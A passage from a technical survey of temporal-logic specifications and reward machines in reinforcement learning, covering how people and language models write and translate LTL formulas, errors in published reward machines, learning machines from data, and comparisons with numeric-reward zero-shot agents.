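There were 1,331 training propositions and 1,000 unseen ones in the zones, and 228 and 226 in the radiation grid. PlatoLTL performed almost as well on the unseen propositions as on the training ones, while DeepLTL and LTL-GNN failed to generalise to them. On training propositions, PlatoLTL's advantage is mainly that it learns faster. Cloete and colleagues found that all three methods reach similar results with enough training, but that the other two need more training as the number of propositions grows. On some endless tasks in the radiation grid, DeepLTL or LTL-GNN visited accepting states more often than PlatoLTL.

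The 1,331 training colours probably form a grid with eleven levels each of red, green and blue, since 1,331 is 11³, and the 1,000 unseen test colours probably lie between them, since 1,000 is 10³. If so, the agents had to fill small gaps in a range they already knew, which is much easier than going beyond it.

In *Reinforcement Learning of Flexible Policies for Symbolic Instructions with Adjustable Mapping Specifications* (2025), an earlier approach, the policy receives a description of what each symbol currently refers to. According to Cloete and colleagues, the method can handle only sequences of places to reach, with one proposition per step. Neither of the PlatoLTL environments provides the separate sensor readings that GenZ-LTL needs to handle unseen colours.

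Parameters can make detection easier too. A program that measures a zone's colour can compare it with any values of r, g and b, so one detector covers every at(r, g, b). In the office, a predicate for grid positions would let a designer send the robot to the printer by giving its coordinates. If the task is to find a printer wherever it is, the designer still needs a detector that recognises printers, and the policy must have trained on a predicate for them.

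## Writing, translating and learning specifications

A robot with perfect event detectors and a flawless policy still does the wrong thing if its formula or reward machine doesn't match what the designer wanted. Mismatches are easy to create because a short formula usually permits far more behaviour than its author intends.

### Three common errors

Suppose a designer wants the robot to deliver the mail and writes G(m → F o), which means that whenever the robot picks up mail, it eventually reaches the office. A robot that never picks up mail also satisfies this formula, because the condition m is never true. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and training can favour it. For example, if the robot earns 1 at the end of a run when the formula holds on the finite trace and 0 otherwise, a robot that always collects the mail but reaches the office in time in only 95 per cent of runs averages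 0.95, while one that stays away from the mail averages 1.

Omitting a requirement from a specification can also lead to unwanted behavior. The formula F(c ∧ F o) requires coffee and then the office but doesn't forbid breaking decorations. If the route across a vase takes four moves and the detour takes six, their discounted returns with γ = 0.9 are 0.73 and 0.59, so the best policy breaks the vase.

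The formula also sets no deadline, so a robot that delivers the coffee next week satisfies it. Discounted methods usually hide this error because they reward speed, but undiscounted methods do not.

| Formula | An unwanted trace that satisfies it | A possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| G(m → F o) | Empty steps for ever | Add F m, which requires at least one pickup |
| F(c ∧ F o) | {coffee}, {decoration}, {office} | Use the "until" form of the errand, or add G ¬d |
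| F(c ∧ F o) | {coffee}, a million empty steps, {office} | Add a deadline |

For example, "reach the office within three steps" is o ∨ X(o ∨ X(o ∨ X o)) in plain LTL.

### How well people read and write temporal logic

The research behind *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began after a speaker made a mistake in a short introduction to LTL and nobody in the audience pointed it out. In the first of four rounds, 90 students in a logic course wrote and answered questions. The researchers then gave three more groups the questions that had revealed the most misconceptions.

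| Group | Errors translating LTL into English | Errors translating English into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL before | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

These rates probably overstate how often people make mistakes on typical formulas, because the questions were chosen to be difficult. However, the formulas were short and had at most three propositions.

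The most common writing error was a missing "always". If a designer writes the decoration rule as ¬d instead of G ¬d, the rule applies only to the first step, and the robot may break every vase after that. When reading formulas, half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 confused "until" with its weak version at least once. Someone who makes this mistake with the coffee errand would think the robot is allowed to wander for ever.

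People did better when deciding whether a particular trace satisfied a formula. Greenman and colleagues found signs of a misconception in 82 of 728 such answers (about 11 per cent), although a yes-or-no question is also easier to get right by guessing.

Checking a whole specification is harder than reading one formula. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people specifications for a robot team in a game of capture the flag. A specification was valid if every plan that satisfied it would win. Participants had to decide whether each specification was valid, allowed some plans that could lose, or could not be satisfied by any plan. Each person judged 30 cases, with an average accuracy of 45 per cent. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

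The participants tended to approve specifications. They were usually right about valid ones but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, the kind of error that a missing decoration rule causes. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that described formal specifications as interpretable, and none had tested this on people other than the authors.

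### Translation by language models

Language models can translate an ordinary sentence into a formula. They have to find the sentence's logical structure and link each phrase to a proposition that the detectors recognise. For example, a warehouse instruction in the benchmark from *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) mentions taking "the long chair" to the loading dock, for which the correct proposition is deliver(bench, loading_dock). Existing systems translated the logical structure with high accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply when they also had to find the right propositions.

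High scores on logical structure may also reflect easy tests, because that benchmark builds its sentences from 43 patterns. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tests translation on a more varied set of 1,475 generated formulas. Fixed rules turned each formula into English, and three language models paraphrased the result. A translation counted as correct only if exactly the same traces satisfied both it and the original formula. The table gives the share of correct translations.

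| Model | Varied formulas | Varied formulas, with examples in the prompt | Older benchmark's patterns | Older patterns, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68% | 69% | 69% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 67% | 74% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 59% | 71% | 74% |
| Mistral Medium | 51% | 54% | 62% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 47% | 67% | 69% |

Accuracy fell as formulas grew larger, nested more temporal operators or needed larger automata. The length of the English sentence mattered much less.

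Some errors come from the English rather than the models. Bayat and colleagues checked the paraphrases that every model had failed on and corrected them where necessary. They rewrote 29 per cent of all paraphrases, which raised average accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The older benchmark has a similar problem. One of its sentences begins "If deliver aid to the safe rescuer holds", but the reference formula begins with "globally", which has no counterpart in the sentence, so a model that translates the sentence literally gets it wrong.

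Claude Opus 4.7 translated 48 per cent of the sentences correctly when they were phrased as instructions to a robot and the propositions referred to coloured regions. Many of these instructions came from random formulas, and few people would give them to a robot. Typical requests may be easier, and newer models may do better.

Studies of ordinary requirements show which mistakes to expect. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that models often reversed an "if-then". Given a rule that only the person who started a call may talk while the others listen, models often left out either the speaker or the listeners, which is the same kind of error as forgetting the decorations.

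Automatic checks of the formula alone miss most of these mistakes. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) tests whether some trace satisfies the formula and another violates it, and its training rewards formulas that pass. In the evaluation, 86 per cent of its formulas passed but only 28 per cent had the intended meaning, so at least 58 per cent passed with the wrong meaning. All three faulty office formulas above would also pass.

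Bayat and colleagues' system therefore translates the formula back into English by fixed rules and asks the user to confirm it. This can catch a reversed "if-then", but may not do so reliably, because participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment tended to approve faulty specifications even in plain English. Bayat and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how much the confirmation step helps.

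### A language model as author of the reward machine

In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) use a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, to write the whole reward machine. Given a description of the task and a picture of the environment, the model produces the machine's states, transitions and rewards, a short Python program to detect each event, and an instruction in English for each state. A second model or a person then criticises the result, and the first model revises it, over several rounds. The main experiments used GPT-4o.

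For a grid world where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, the model wrote this machine:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | Agent has the key | u₁ | 0.2 |
| u₁ | Agent no longer has the key | u₀ | −0.2 |
| u₁ | Door is open | u₂ | 0.3 |
| u₂ | Agent is at the goal | u₃ | 1 |

The agent receives these rewards in addition to the environment's own. Its policy also receives an embedding of the instruction for the machine's current state, a vector that a language model computes from the text. Instructions such as "pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" have similar embeddings whichever machine they appear in, so the policy can reuse skills in a new task.

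Creus Castanver and colleagues tested the method in four kinds of environment, with three training runs per result:

| Environment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grid worlds with keys and doors | The same learner (DQN) alone; DQN with a curiosity bonus; a language model choosing the actions | ARM-FM earned more on the key-and-door task at every grid size, and alone solved three harder tasks |
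| A Minecraft-like world: wood, stone, iron, then a diamond | The same learner with a reward only for the diamond | ARM-FM consistently completed the sequence; the other agent made little progress |
| Robot-arm tasks | The same learner with a reward only for success | Higher success rates in most tasks |
| Up to ten grid tasks learned together | ARM-FM without its rewards, without the embeddings, or without both | Only the full method kept a high success rate with ten tasks |

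In the first three environments, the comparison agents lacked the machine's memory and its intermediate rewards, which the detectors computed from the simulator's internal data. Those results show that the full method helps, but not how much the machine structure contributes. The last experiment separates the components better by including agents that got the rewards without the embeddings. These agents could learn several tasks but struggled because they had no information about the current subgoal.

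For the zero-shot test, the researchers trained an agent on two tasks, A and B, and then gave it a newly written reward machine for a third task, C, made of similar subgoals. The agent completed C without further training. This shows that transfer is possible, but the test doesn't measure the success rate over many unseen tasks. The policy also receives only one subgoal at a time, so it is myopic, like other methods of that kind.

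People had to correct some of the machines. One lacked a transition for dropping the key, and another gave too few intermediate rewards. In the robot-arm tasks, the original rewards led the agent to grasp the object without moving it, so a person changed the reward values. The team also had open language models write machines for 1,000 grid tasks. Larger models made fewer mistakes, but another language model judged the results.

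The published machines still contain errors. Creus Castanver and colleagues prove that the added rewards do not change which policies are optimal if, among other conditions, no loop through the machine has a positive total reward, and they write that all their machines meet this condition. However, the printed robot-arm machine gives 0.2 for approaching the object and 0.4 for grasping it, then deducts only 0.4 for letting go and returns to the start, so each loop adds 0.2. Completing the task gives at most 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.9, which is less than the total from fifteen loops. The agents' success rates suggest that they did not usually exploit this, but agents trained for longer might learn to.

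The reward machine for the Minecraft-like world assigns the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to transitions it does not have, so as written it gives a reward only for wood. The agents still learned the whole sequence, so the software used in the experiments evidently handled those rewards differently.

### Learning a machine from recorded rewards

A program can also infer the reward machine from recorded traces and rewards. The usual goal is to find the smallest machine that reproduces every recorded reward. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) uses a solver for logical constraints to search for a machine that fits the records, first with one state, then with two, and so on until the search succeeds. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

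Even the smallest machine that fits the recordings is rarely unique. Suppose the recordings contain only two runs of the coffee errand, one with the trace {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office} and a reward of 1 at the end, and one with the trace {}, {}, {office} and no reward. A machine with the states u₀, u₁ and t fits both. But mail, decoration and the locations A to D appear in neither trace, so each of these six events could lead from u₀ or u₁ to any of the three states. That gives 3¹² = 531,441 machines of the same size that fit the data.

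The reward machines that fit the recordings differ on unseen traces. For the trace {coffee}, {decoration}, {office}, some give a reward of 1 and others 0, and the recordings don't determine which is right.

More varied recordings leave fewer possible machines. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) requires goal traces to end in the accepting state, dead-end traces in the rejecting state and incomplete traces in neither. One dead-end trace with a broken decoration would therefore rule out many of the wrong machines, but a well-trained robot avoids decorations, so its recordings contain few such traces. Parac and colleagues point out this bias and add artificial traces generated from the machine learned so far. These traces keep earlier knowledge in the data, but they cannot supply a rule that is missing from both the recordings and the earlier machine.

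Noisy rewards are another difficulty. If the same trace earns 0.9 in one run and 1.1 in another, no ordinary reward machine can reproduce both. Without such a contradiction, the solver may still return a very large machine that fits the noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a simple remedy, repeating each trace many times and averaging the rewards, but this works only if the agent can repeat a trace on demand.

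If the agent cannot observe the whole environment state, the smallest machine that explains all the recorded rewards may not be the most useful. For example, a robot may need a larger machine to remember which room contains the printer. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) therefore looks for a machine that helps predict the next observation and reward, with a limit on its number of states.

### Learning a machine from demonstrations

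Demonstrations often come without rewards, but the actions can still show which histories lead to different machine states. Suppose a robot at (4, 6) goes left if it has no coffee and down if it has some. The two histories lead to different actions in the same cell, so they must lead to different machine states. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) collects such pairs of histories and searches for the smallest machine in which the two histories in each pair reach different states. It then calculates rewards that make the demonstrated policy optimal.

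Histories of up to |S| × u² steps are provably sufficient to find a machine with the same optimal policy as the true one in that environment, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper limit on the number of machine states. For a patrol of four rooms, with 16 cells and four machine states, the bound is 256 steps, but six-step histories were enough for the search to find only the true machine, apart from different names for its states.

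In another example, a robot must stack blocks in arrangement a and then b, without passing through a forbidden arrangement d. After success or failure, no action affects the reward, so the demonstrator acts at random. The search found more than 1,000 four-state machines that fit this behaviour. The smallest machine that fit had three states and merged success and failure into one final state. A designer who counted runs that reached that state would count failures as successes.

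*Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz, 2022) applied a similar approach to the office grid. Its method learned an automaton from optimal demonstrations, and then a reward for each of the automaton's states. It succeeded on all four multi-stage tasks, including coffee delivery, while two standard methods for learning rewards from demonstrations failed. Those methods had no memory of earlier events, so they could not have represented the tasks.

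All these approaches need event detectors. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab and colleagues (2026) learn the labelling function together with the machine. Their method can request longer demonstrations when the existing ones leave too many possibilities. The learned events have numbers instead of names, so a designer would have to work out what each one means before using it in a new specification.

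### Checks before training

Many of these errors are easy to find before training. A short program can confirm that every reward belongs to an existing transition and that no loop has a positive total reward. These checks would have caught both errors in the printed ARM-FM machines.

Model checking, which searches all possible runs of a system for one that breaks a given rule, can find errors in a formula's meaning. For the mail formula, the designer asks for a trace that satisfies G(m → F o) ∧ G ¬m. The software returns a run without any mail, which shows that the formula can be satisfied vacuously. For F(c ∧ F o), asking for a satisfying trace that contains a decoration reveals the missing rule. But a designer who forgot decorations when writing the formula may also forget to ask about them.

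A program can also test a proposed translation on example traces. English and colleagues supply one satisfying and one violating trace for each formula in their benchmark. If two people or models translate the same sentence differently, software can produce a trace that satisfies one formula but violates the other. The user then only has to decide whether that trace is acceptable, which is the kind of question Greenman and colleagues' participants answered best.

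Simulation tests the specification together with the environment and the detectors. The office has 216 product states, so a planning algorithm can compute the best policy almost instantly, and a designer who watched a few runs would notice if the robot walked over vases or avoided the mail. Planning can also expose impossible tasks. Bayat and colleagues' software found a working controller for 97 per cent of the correctly translated robot instructions that it could handle, and all of those controllers satisfied their formulas. For a larger environment, a designer can run the same test on a simplified map, but may miss problems that appear only on the full one.

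These checks also work on combinations that no agent has trained on. "Deliver the mail" and "never enter the mail room" are each reasonable, but they are impossible to satisfy together if the mail is always in that room. A model checker given a map of the building can find the conflict as soon as a designer combines the two formulas.

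## Comparison with flat numeric rewards

A designer can write, combine and check specifications without training an agent, but that doesn't mean an agent trained with them will behave more predictably on unseen tasks than one trained with a flat numeric reward. Most experiments can't settle this because the agents they compare differ in several ways at once, such as what memory they have, what intermediate rewards they receive and how they process sensor readings.

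### What a fair comparison holds fixed

In a fair comparison, the two agents differ only in their access to the structure of the task. They train on the same tasks, with the same amount of data and networks of the same size. Both also receive the output of the labelling function at every step, because an agent that has to recognise the coffee machine from raw pixels has a harder problem whatever its reward.

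The agents being compared should also have the same training objective. GenZ-LTL treats avoidance as a separate constraint, which probably explains part of its low violation rate. An agent with flat rewards could use the same constraint if it received a second number for violations. Comparing GenZ-LTL with a flat-reward agent that lacks this constraint therefore means attributing to the specification a benefit that comes from the objective.

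Structure can act in three places, and each needs its own test.

| Place | What the structure supplies | A test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | Memory of earlier events | The same agent with and without the machine state |
| The learner | Rewards for situations the agent was not in | The same agent with and without counterfactual experiences |
| The policy's input | A description of the new task | The same agent with the specification or with an arbitrary task number |

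Toro Icarte and colleagues isolated the second, because their baseline also received the machine state. Vaezipoor and colleagues came closest to isolating the third, though none of their agents received an unseen task as numbers. The agents shared the same learning algorithm, tasks and event detectors, and differed mainly in how they encoded the formula and whether they progressed it.

An arbitrary task number is a weak baseline for comparison with a formula. If "task 17" means coffee and then the office, the number works as well as the formula during training. But for an unseen task, a number such as "task 5,001" gives the agent no information about what to do. Existing agents that receive the new task's rewards for a sample of situations would be a stronger baseline.

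### The same rewards give the same optimal policies

Suppose a program runs the coffee machine's rules and, after each move, sends the agent only the robot's position, the machine state as a number, and the reward. The agent never sees the rules, so its reward is flat. But it faces the same product MDP as an agent that can read them, so any policy earns the same return in both cases and the optimal policies are the same.

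This equivalence holds for one task at a time. A new task has its own product MDP and its own optimal policies, which an agent can't work out just from having earned the right rewards on old tasks. So the memory in the reward cannot by itself explain success on unseen tasks.

The argument assumes that the agent receives the machine state. Without it, the agent must work out the state from what has happened so far, and Vaezipoor and colleagues note that decision problems with hidden states are much harder in theory. The coffee errand requires the agent to remember only one fact, but some machines in earlier experiments had 26 states.

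The argument also concerns optimal policies, but training stops before it reaches them. Q-learning with counterfactual experiences converges to the same policy as ordinary Q-learning and needs fewer steps in the environment. An agent that learns its training tasks better may also do better on new ones, so structure in the learner could help indirectly.

Numbering machine states consistently across tasks also gives some of the structure to an agent that is supposed to have none. If state 1 means "only the office remains" in both the coffee task and the mail task, a network can reuse what it learned in one task for the other. If state 1 instead means "nothing fetched yet" in the mail task, the optimal policies are the same apart from the renaming, but the shared network has to unlearn the link between state 1 and going to the office. A careful experiment would shuffle the state numbers separately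 for each task.

A new task needs correct numeric rewards, and a reward machine can compute them from events. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, the machine's rewards were harder to exploit than those of a network trained on whole tasks, so composing a reward can improve it even when the agent receives only numbers.

### Tasks that no Markovian reward expresses

If the agent has no access to the machine state, there are tasks that no reward function can express. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies which preferences a Markovian reward can express. The preferences must satisfy four standard axioms of rational choice and a fifth about time. Under the fifth, placing the same step t before two possible futures multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed factor γ(t).

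The coffee errand violates this axiom if the state is only the robot's position. Without coffee, entering the office and waiting outside are both worth 0. After a visit to the coffee machine, entering the office is worth 1 and waiting is still worth 0. No factor can turn a difference of 0 into a difference of 1, so no combination of rewards and discounts can express the errand.

David Abel and colleagues prove a more general result in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of runs, and show that each kind includes tasks that no Markovian reward captures. One such task is to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is, and another has the form of an "exclusive or".

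Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms and switches on a red or a green lamp in each. The two colours must differ, but either order is fine. The choice of lamp doesn't affect where the robot goes next, so a policy's return is the sum of what it earns in the first room and what it earns in the second. This gives

value(red, green) + value(green, red) = value(red, red) + value(green, green)

because both sides contain the same four amounts. The two acceptable policies therefore cannot both be worth more than the two unacceptable ones, whatever the rewards.

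Such cases also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, they found sets that no flat numeric reward could express.

A designer who doesn't mind which order the robot uses can avoid the problem by giving a reward of 1 for red in the first room and 1 for green in the second. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that a Markovian reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal if that policy depends only on the current state. But the designer's reward gives nothing for green and then red, while it gives 1 per round for red in both rooms. Because training often ends with a policy that isn't the best, Skalse and Abate ask whether a reward ranks all policies correctly.

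### What a larger state repairs

The lamp problem disappears once the state includes the colour of the last lamp. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for every lamp whose colour differs from the previous one, and both acceptable policies receive the maximum reward. A small reward machine can store that colour. Bowling and colleagues show that if preferences satisfy the first four axioms, a history-dependent reward always exists, and the reward at each step is the change in the value of the history so far. In general, computing this reward requires remembering the whole history. A reward machine covers the cases where a finite memory is enough.

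Memory can also help an agent that is averse to risk. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second payment of 0 or 1. If its score is the average total minus three times the variance of the total, always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first payment always makes the total 1, so it scores 1. An agent can follow this second policy only if it remembers the first payment.

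Flat numeric rewards have other limits that no amount of agent memory removes. For example, a designer may want the robot to make as many deliveries as possible while breaking a decoration in at most 5 per cent of runs.

| Policy | Runs with a delivery | Runs with a broken decoration | Designer's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 0% | Second |
| Moderate | 70% | 4% | First |
| Hasty | 99% | 6% | Last |

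If a delivery earns a reward of 1 and a broken decoration subtracts w, the moderate policy beats the careful one only when w is below 2.5 and beats the hasty one only when w is above 14.5, so no value of w ranks the moderate policy first. Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markovian reward ranks policies correctly by several objectives, some fixed weighting of those objectives does too. For limits of this kind, no weighting works except in degenerate cases, so no Markovian reward does either.

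A longer memory doesn't help because the ranking violates another axiom, independence. The designer prefers the moderate policy to the hasty one, but this preference reverses if a coin toss decides between each of them and the careful policy. The hasty mixture breaks decorations in 3 per cent of runs, which is acceptable, and delivers in 79.5 per cent, so the designer prefers it to the moderate mixture, which delivers in 65 per cent. A ranking by average reward can't reverse in this way, even if the reward depends on the whole history. Ranking policies by a reward machine's average reward or by the probability of satisfying an LTL formula has the same limit, since both are averages over runs.

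Skalse and Abate also describe tasks about what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". In any one building, a designer can list the rooms that lock and penalise entering them. But unless the requirement is trivial, no single reward works in every building. LTL doesn't help, because its formulas describe only what happens in a run, so the designer would have to add a proposition such as "in a room with no way back" and build a detector for it.

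More expressive languages exist, but *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 and finds none that is both expressive enough to cover the others and easy to optimise. Reward machines and LTL can each rank policies in ways that the other cannot. Specifications can express some things that Markovian rewards over positions cannot, mainly because they have memory. A flat reward with the same memory recovers that part of the advantage.

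### Agents that receive a new reward function

The strongest case for flat rewards comes from agents that accept a new numeric reward function at test time. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) defines a zero-shot agent as one that, after an initial phase without rewards, can solve any task in a given environment without further learning or planning. Researchers also call such agents behavioural foundation models.

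The simplest version uses successor features. The designer or a learning algorithm chooses features φ(s) of each state, and every reward is a weighted sum of them, r(s) = φ(s)·w. For each stored policy, the agent learns ψ, the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. The policy's value on a new task is ψ·w, so a new task needs only new weights.

Suppose three policies start from the same cell, with γ = 0.9. The first policy steps on a decoration on move 1, reaches the coffee machine on move 3 and stays there. The second takes a detour and reaches the coffee machine on move 6. The third reaches the mail on move 4.

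| Policy | Coffee | Mail | Decoration | Value with weights 1, 0.5, −1 | Value with weights 1, 0.5, −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short way to the coffee | 8.1 | 0 | 1 | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| Detour to the coffee | 5.9 | 0 | 0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| To the mail | 0 | 7.3 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Changing the penalty from 1 to 3 changes the agent's choice immediately. The agent can also switch between stored policies during a new task. The usual rule, given in *Visual Semantic Planning using Deep Successor Representations* (2017), is to take the action with the highest value under any stored policy.

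A formula with "until" rules out the short way altogether. With the numeric reward, however, the robot keeps receiving reward for coffee as long as it stays at the machine, so arriving three moves earlier is worth 2.2, which is more than the first penalty.

Newer agents replace the stored policies with a single network that takes a task vector z as input. The best-known method, forward-backward representations, also learns the features. It starts from the successor measure M(s, a, s⁺), which is the discounted time the agent can expect to spend in each future state s⁺ after taking action a in state s. Two networks approximate this measure as a product:

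M(s, a, s⁺) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺)

During training, software draws random vectors z, trains F and B to match the visits in the recorded data, and trains the policy for each z to choose the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. This training uses no task rewards.

At test time, the designer supplies rewards for a sample of states, and the agent sets z to the average of r(s)B(s) over the sample. The policy for that z is then ready to use. This works because the value of an action is the sum of M(s, a, s⁺)r(s⁺) over future states. Replacing M with F·B and moving F outside the sum gives F·z, apart from a correction for how often each state occurs in the data.

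### Where linearity fails

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that forward-backward representations can in theory handle any reward function, while successor features handle only rewards built from their chosen features. In practice, z has a limited length. A reward over the office's 108 positions consists of 108 numbers, so if z has 50, many different rewards produce the same z and hence the same behaviour.

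Agents that use successor features usually find z by least squares, which minimises the average squared error between the real rewards and φ(s)·z. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* that a fit with a small average error can still rank states in the wrong order.

In an extreme case, a single feature has the value 1 at the coffee machine and 2 at four other cells. The true reward is 1 at the coffee machine and 0 at the other cells. Least squares gives z = 1/17, so the predicted reward is about 0.06 at the coffee machine and 0.12 at the other cells. The robot therefore avoids the coffee machine. Any negative z would rank the cells correctly, although the predicted rewards would be further from the true ones.

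Tu and colleagues' method, BLS, starts from the least-squares answer and adjusts z by gradient descent. One part of its objective widens the gap between the predicted rewards of high-reward and low-reward states:

log Σ exp(−φ(s)·z) over high-reward states + log Σ exp(φ(s)·z) over low-reward states

In the coffee example, this expression equals z + log 4, so reducing it pushes z below zero. The second part keeps the predictions close to those of least squares. Tasks with sparse rewards need more of the first part, and tasks with dense rewards need more of the second.

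Frans and colleagues' 2024 method avoids the linear formula by training a network to turn a set of states and their rewards into a task vector. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) counts the method among behavioural foundation models. Its success depends on whether the rewards invented for training resemble the new task's reward, much as LTL2Action's success depends on its training formulas.

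### Results with numeric rewards

Tu and colleagues tested five ways of learning features on nine navigation and object-handling tasks from the OGBench benchmark. The table shows average success rates, in per cent, over three seeds.

| Features | State readings: least squares, BLS | Images: least squares, BLS |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0, 18.0 | 24.5, 30.3 |
| ICVF | 25.8, 28.3 | 23.2, 23.3 |
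| HILP | 31.1, 39.1 | 33.4, 39.4 |
| Forward-backward | 40.8, 44.8 | 37.5, 39.1 |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6, 45.3 | 35.7, 39.8 |

Success rates varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With state readings and BLS, the forward-backward agent succeeded in 88.8 per cent of runs on one maze task but only 3.1 per cent on a task with two cubes. BLS also made some results worse. On another maze task, the success rate fell from 51.5 to 45.7 per cent.

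Longer task vectors did not solve the problem. On one maze task with HILP features, least squares succeeded 74.3 per cent of the time with 50 features but only 9.2 per cent with 500, while BLS stayed between 79 and 88 per cent. A designer using least squares could hardly have predicted this drop from the length of the vector.

Practice on the new task did not necessarily help either. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) proposes two methods, ReLA and LoLA, that adjust z through trial and error. In Tu and colleagues' tests with state readings, averaged over the five kinds of features, ReLA reached 20.8 per cent and LoLA 27.7 per cent after 20 practice runs per task. Least squares reached 28.7 per cent and BLS 35.1 per cent without any practice. Tu and colleagues developed BLS, so their numbers may understate what the older methods could achieve with careful tuning.

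Tu and colleagues also used HILP features to train an agent that receives the goal itself instead of rewards. It averaged 37.7 per cent, against 39.1 for BLS and 31.1 for least squares. For single goals, an agent that infers the task from numeric rewards can therefore do about as well as one that is told the goal. The comparison doesn't cover sequences of goals or rules about what to avoid on the way.

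These success rates are much lower than GenZ-LTL's on SpecRLBench, but the two sets of results are hard to compare because the robots and tasks differ, and the OGBench agents learn from recorded data while the SpecRLBench agents practise in the environment.

### The missing memory

Zero-shot methods for numeric rewards normally assume that the reward depends only on the state, as in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) adds memory for agents that cannot observe the whole state, but still assumes that the test reward depends only on the final state of the recorded sequence. Such an agent cannot carry out the coffee errand from position alone.

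Adding the machine state is not enough for an unseen task. The agent learned in advance how its actions change the state, but a new machine has its own rules for moving between machine states, and a sample of rewards doesn't supply them. In effect, a new machine creates a new environment, which is outside Touati and colleagues' definition.

A designer can instead give the agent a fixed memory before training. A record of which propositions have been true so far is enough for "coffee, then office". It fails for "A, then B, then C", because a robot that arrives at C after visiting B and then A has the same record as one that visited them in the right order. A list of the last three events keeps the order, but the robot forgets the coffee if it passes three other marked places on the way to the office. A reward machine adapts the memory to each task, whereas a fixed memory limits the agent to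 tasks that fit it.

The reward machine can also run outside the agent. Software first sends rewards for reaching the coffee while avoiding decorations, and the agent computes a task vector from them. Once the robot has the coffee, the software sends new rewards for reaching the office. The policy receives only the vector computed from these numeric rewards. However, it pursues one subgoal at a time, so it is myopic unless the rewards also reflect later subgoals.

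*Planning with a Learned Policy Basis to Optimally Solve Complex Tasks* (Kuric, Infante et al., 2024) combines successor features with a task automaton. The agent learns policies for a set of subproblems. It can then solve a new task made of the same subproblems optimally by planning on the automaton, without further learning.

The earlier example with two coffee machines shows how numbers can carry the look-ahead. Give each machine its own feature, weighted by the discounted value of the walk that follows, which takes nine moves from the nearer machine and three from the farther one:

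| Coffee machine | Discounted feature | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Farther | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 | 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 | 0.48 |

The robot now chooses the farther machine, which makes the whole errand shorter. The policies use plain numeric weights, but the automaton determines those weights. Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead contrast successor features, which handle linear preferences over features, with the skills in their own method, which can also be combined through "not" and temporal order. Kuric and colleagues' method suggests that the two approaches can be used together.

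### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to compare successor-feature or forward-backward agents directly with policies that take an LTL formula as input. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (2026) describes the two approaches as separate routes to zero-shot behaviour. A direct test could run four agents on the letter grid or the coloured zones, where results for several LTL methods already exist.

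| Agent | What it receives about a new task |
|---|---|
| No description | Nothing |
| Numbers for the whole task | Rewards for sampled combinations of state and recent events |
| Numbers for each stage | New reward samples whenever software moves the machine to another state |
| Specification | The remaining formula or a list of subgoals |

All four would receive the same event labels and fixed-length record of recent events, and would learn from the same recorded moves. Software can compute the formula rewards for those recordings afterwards, so the specification agent wouldn't need extra practice. The test tasks would include longer sequences and unseen conjunctions, all short enough to fit the record. The researchers would report success and violation rates for each task and seed.

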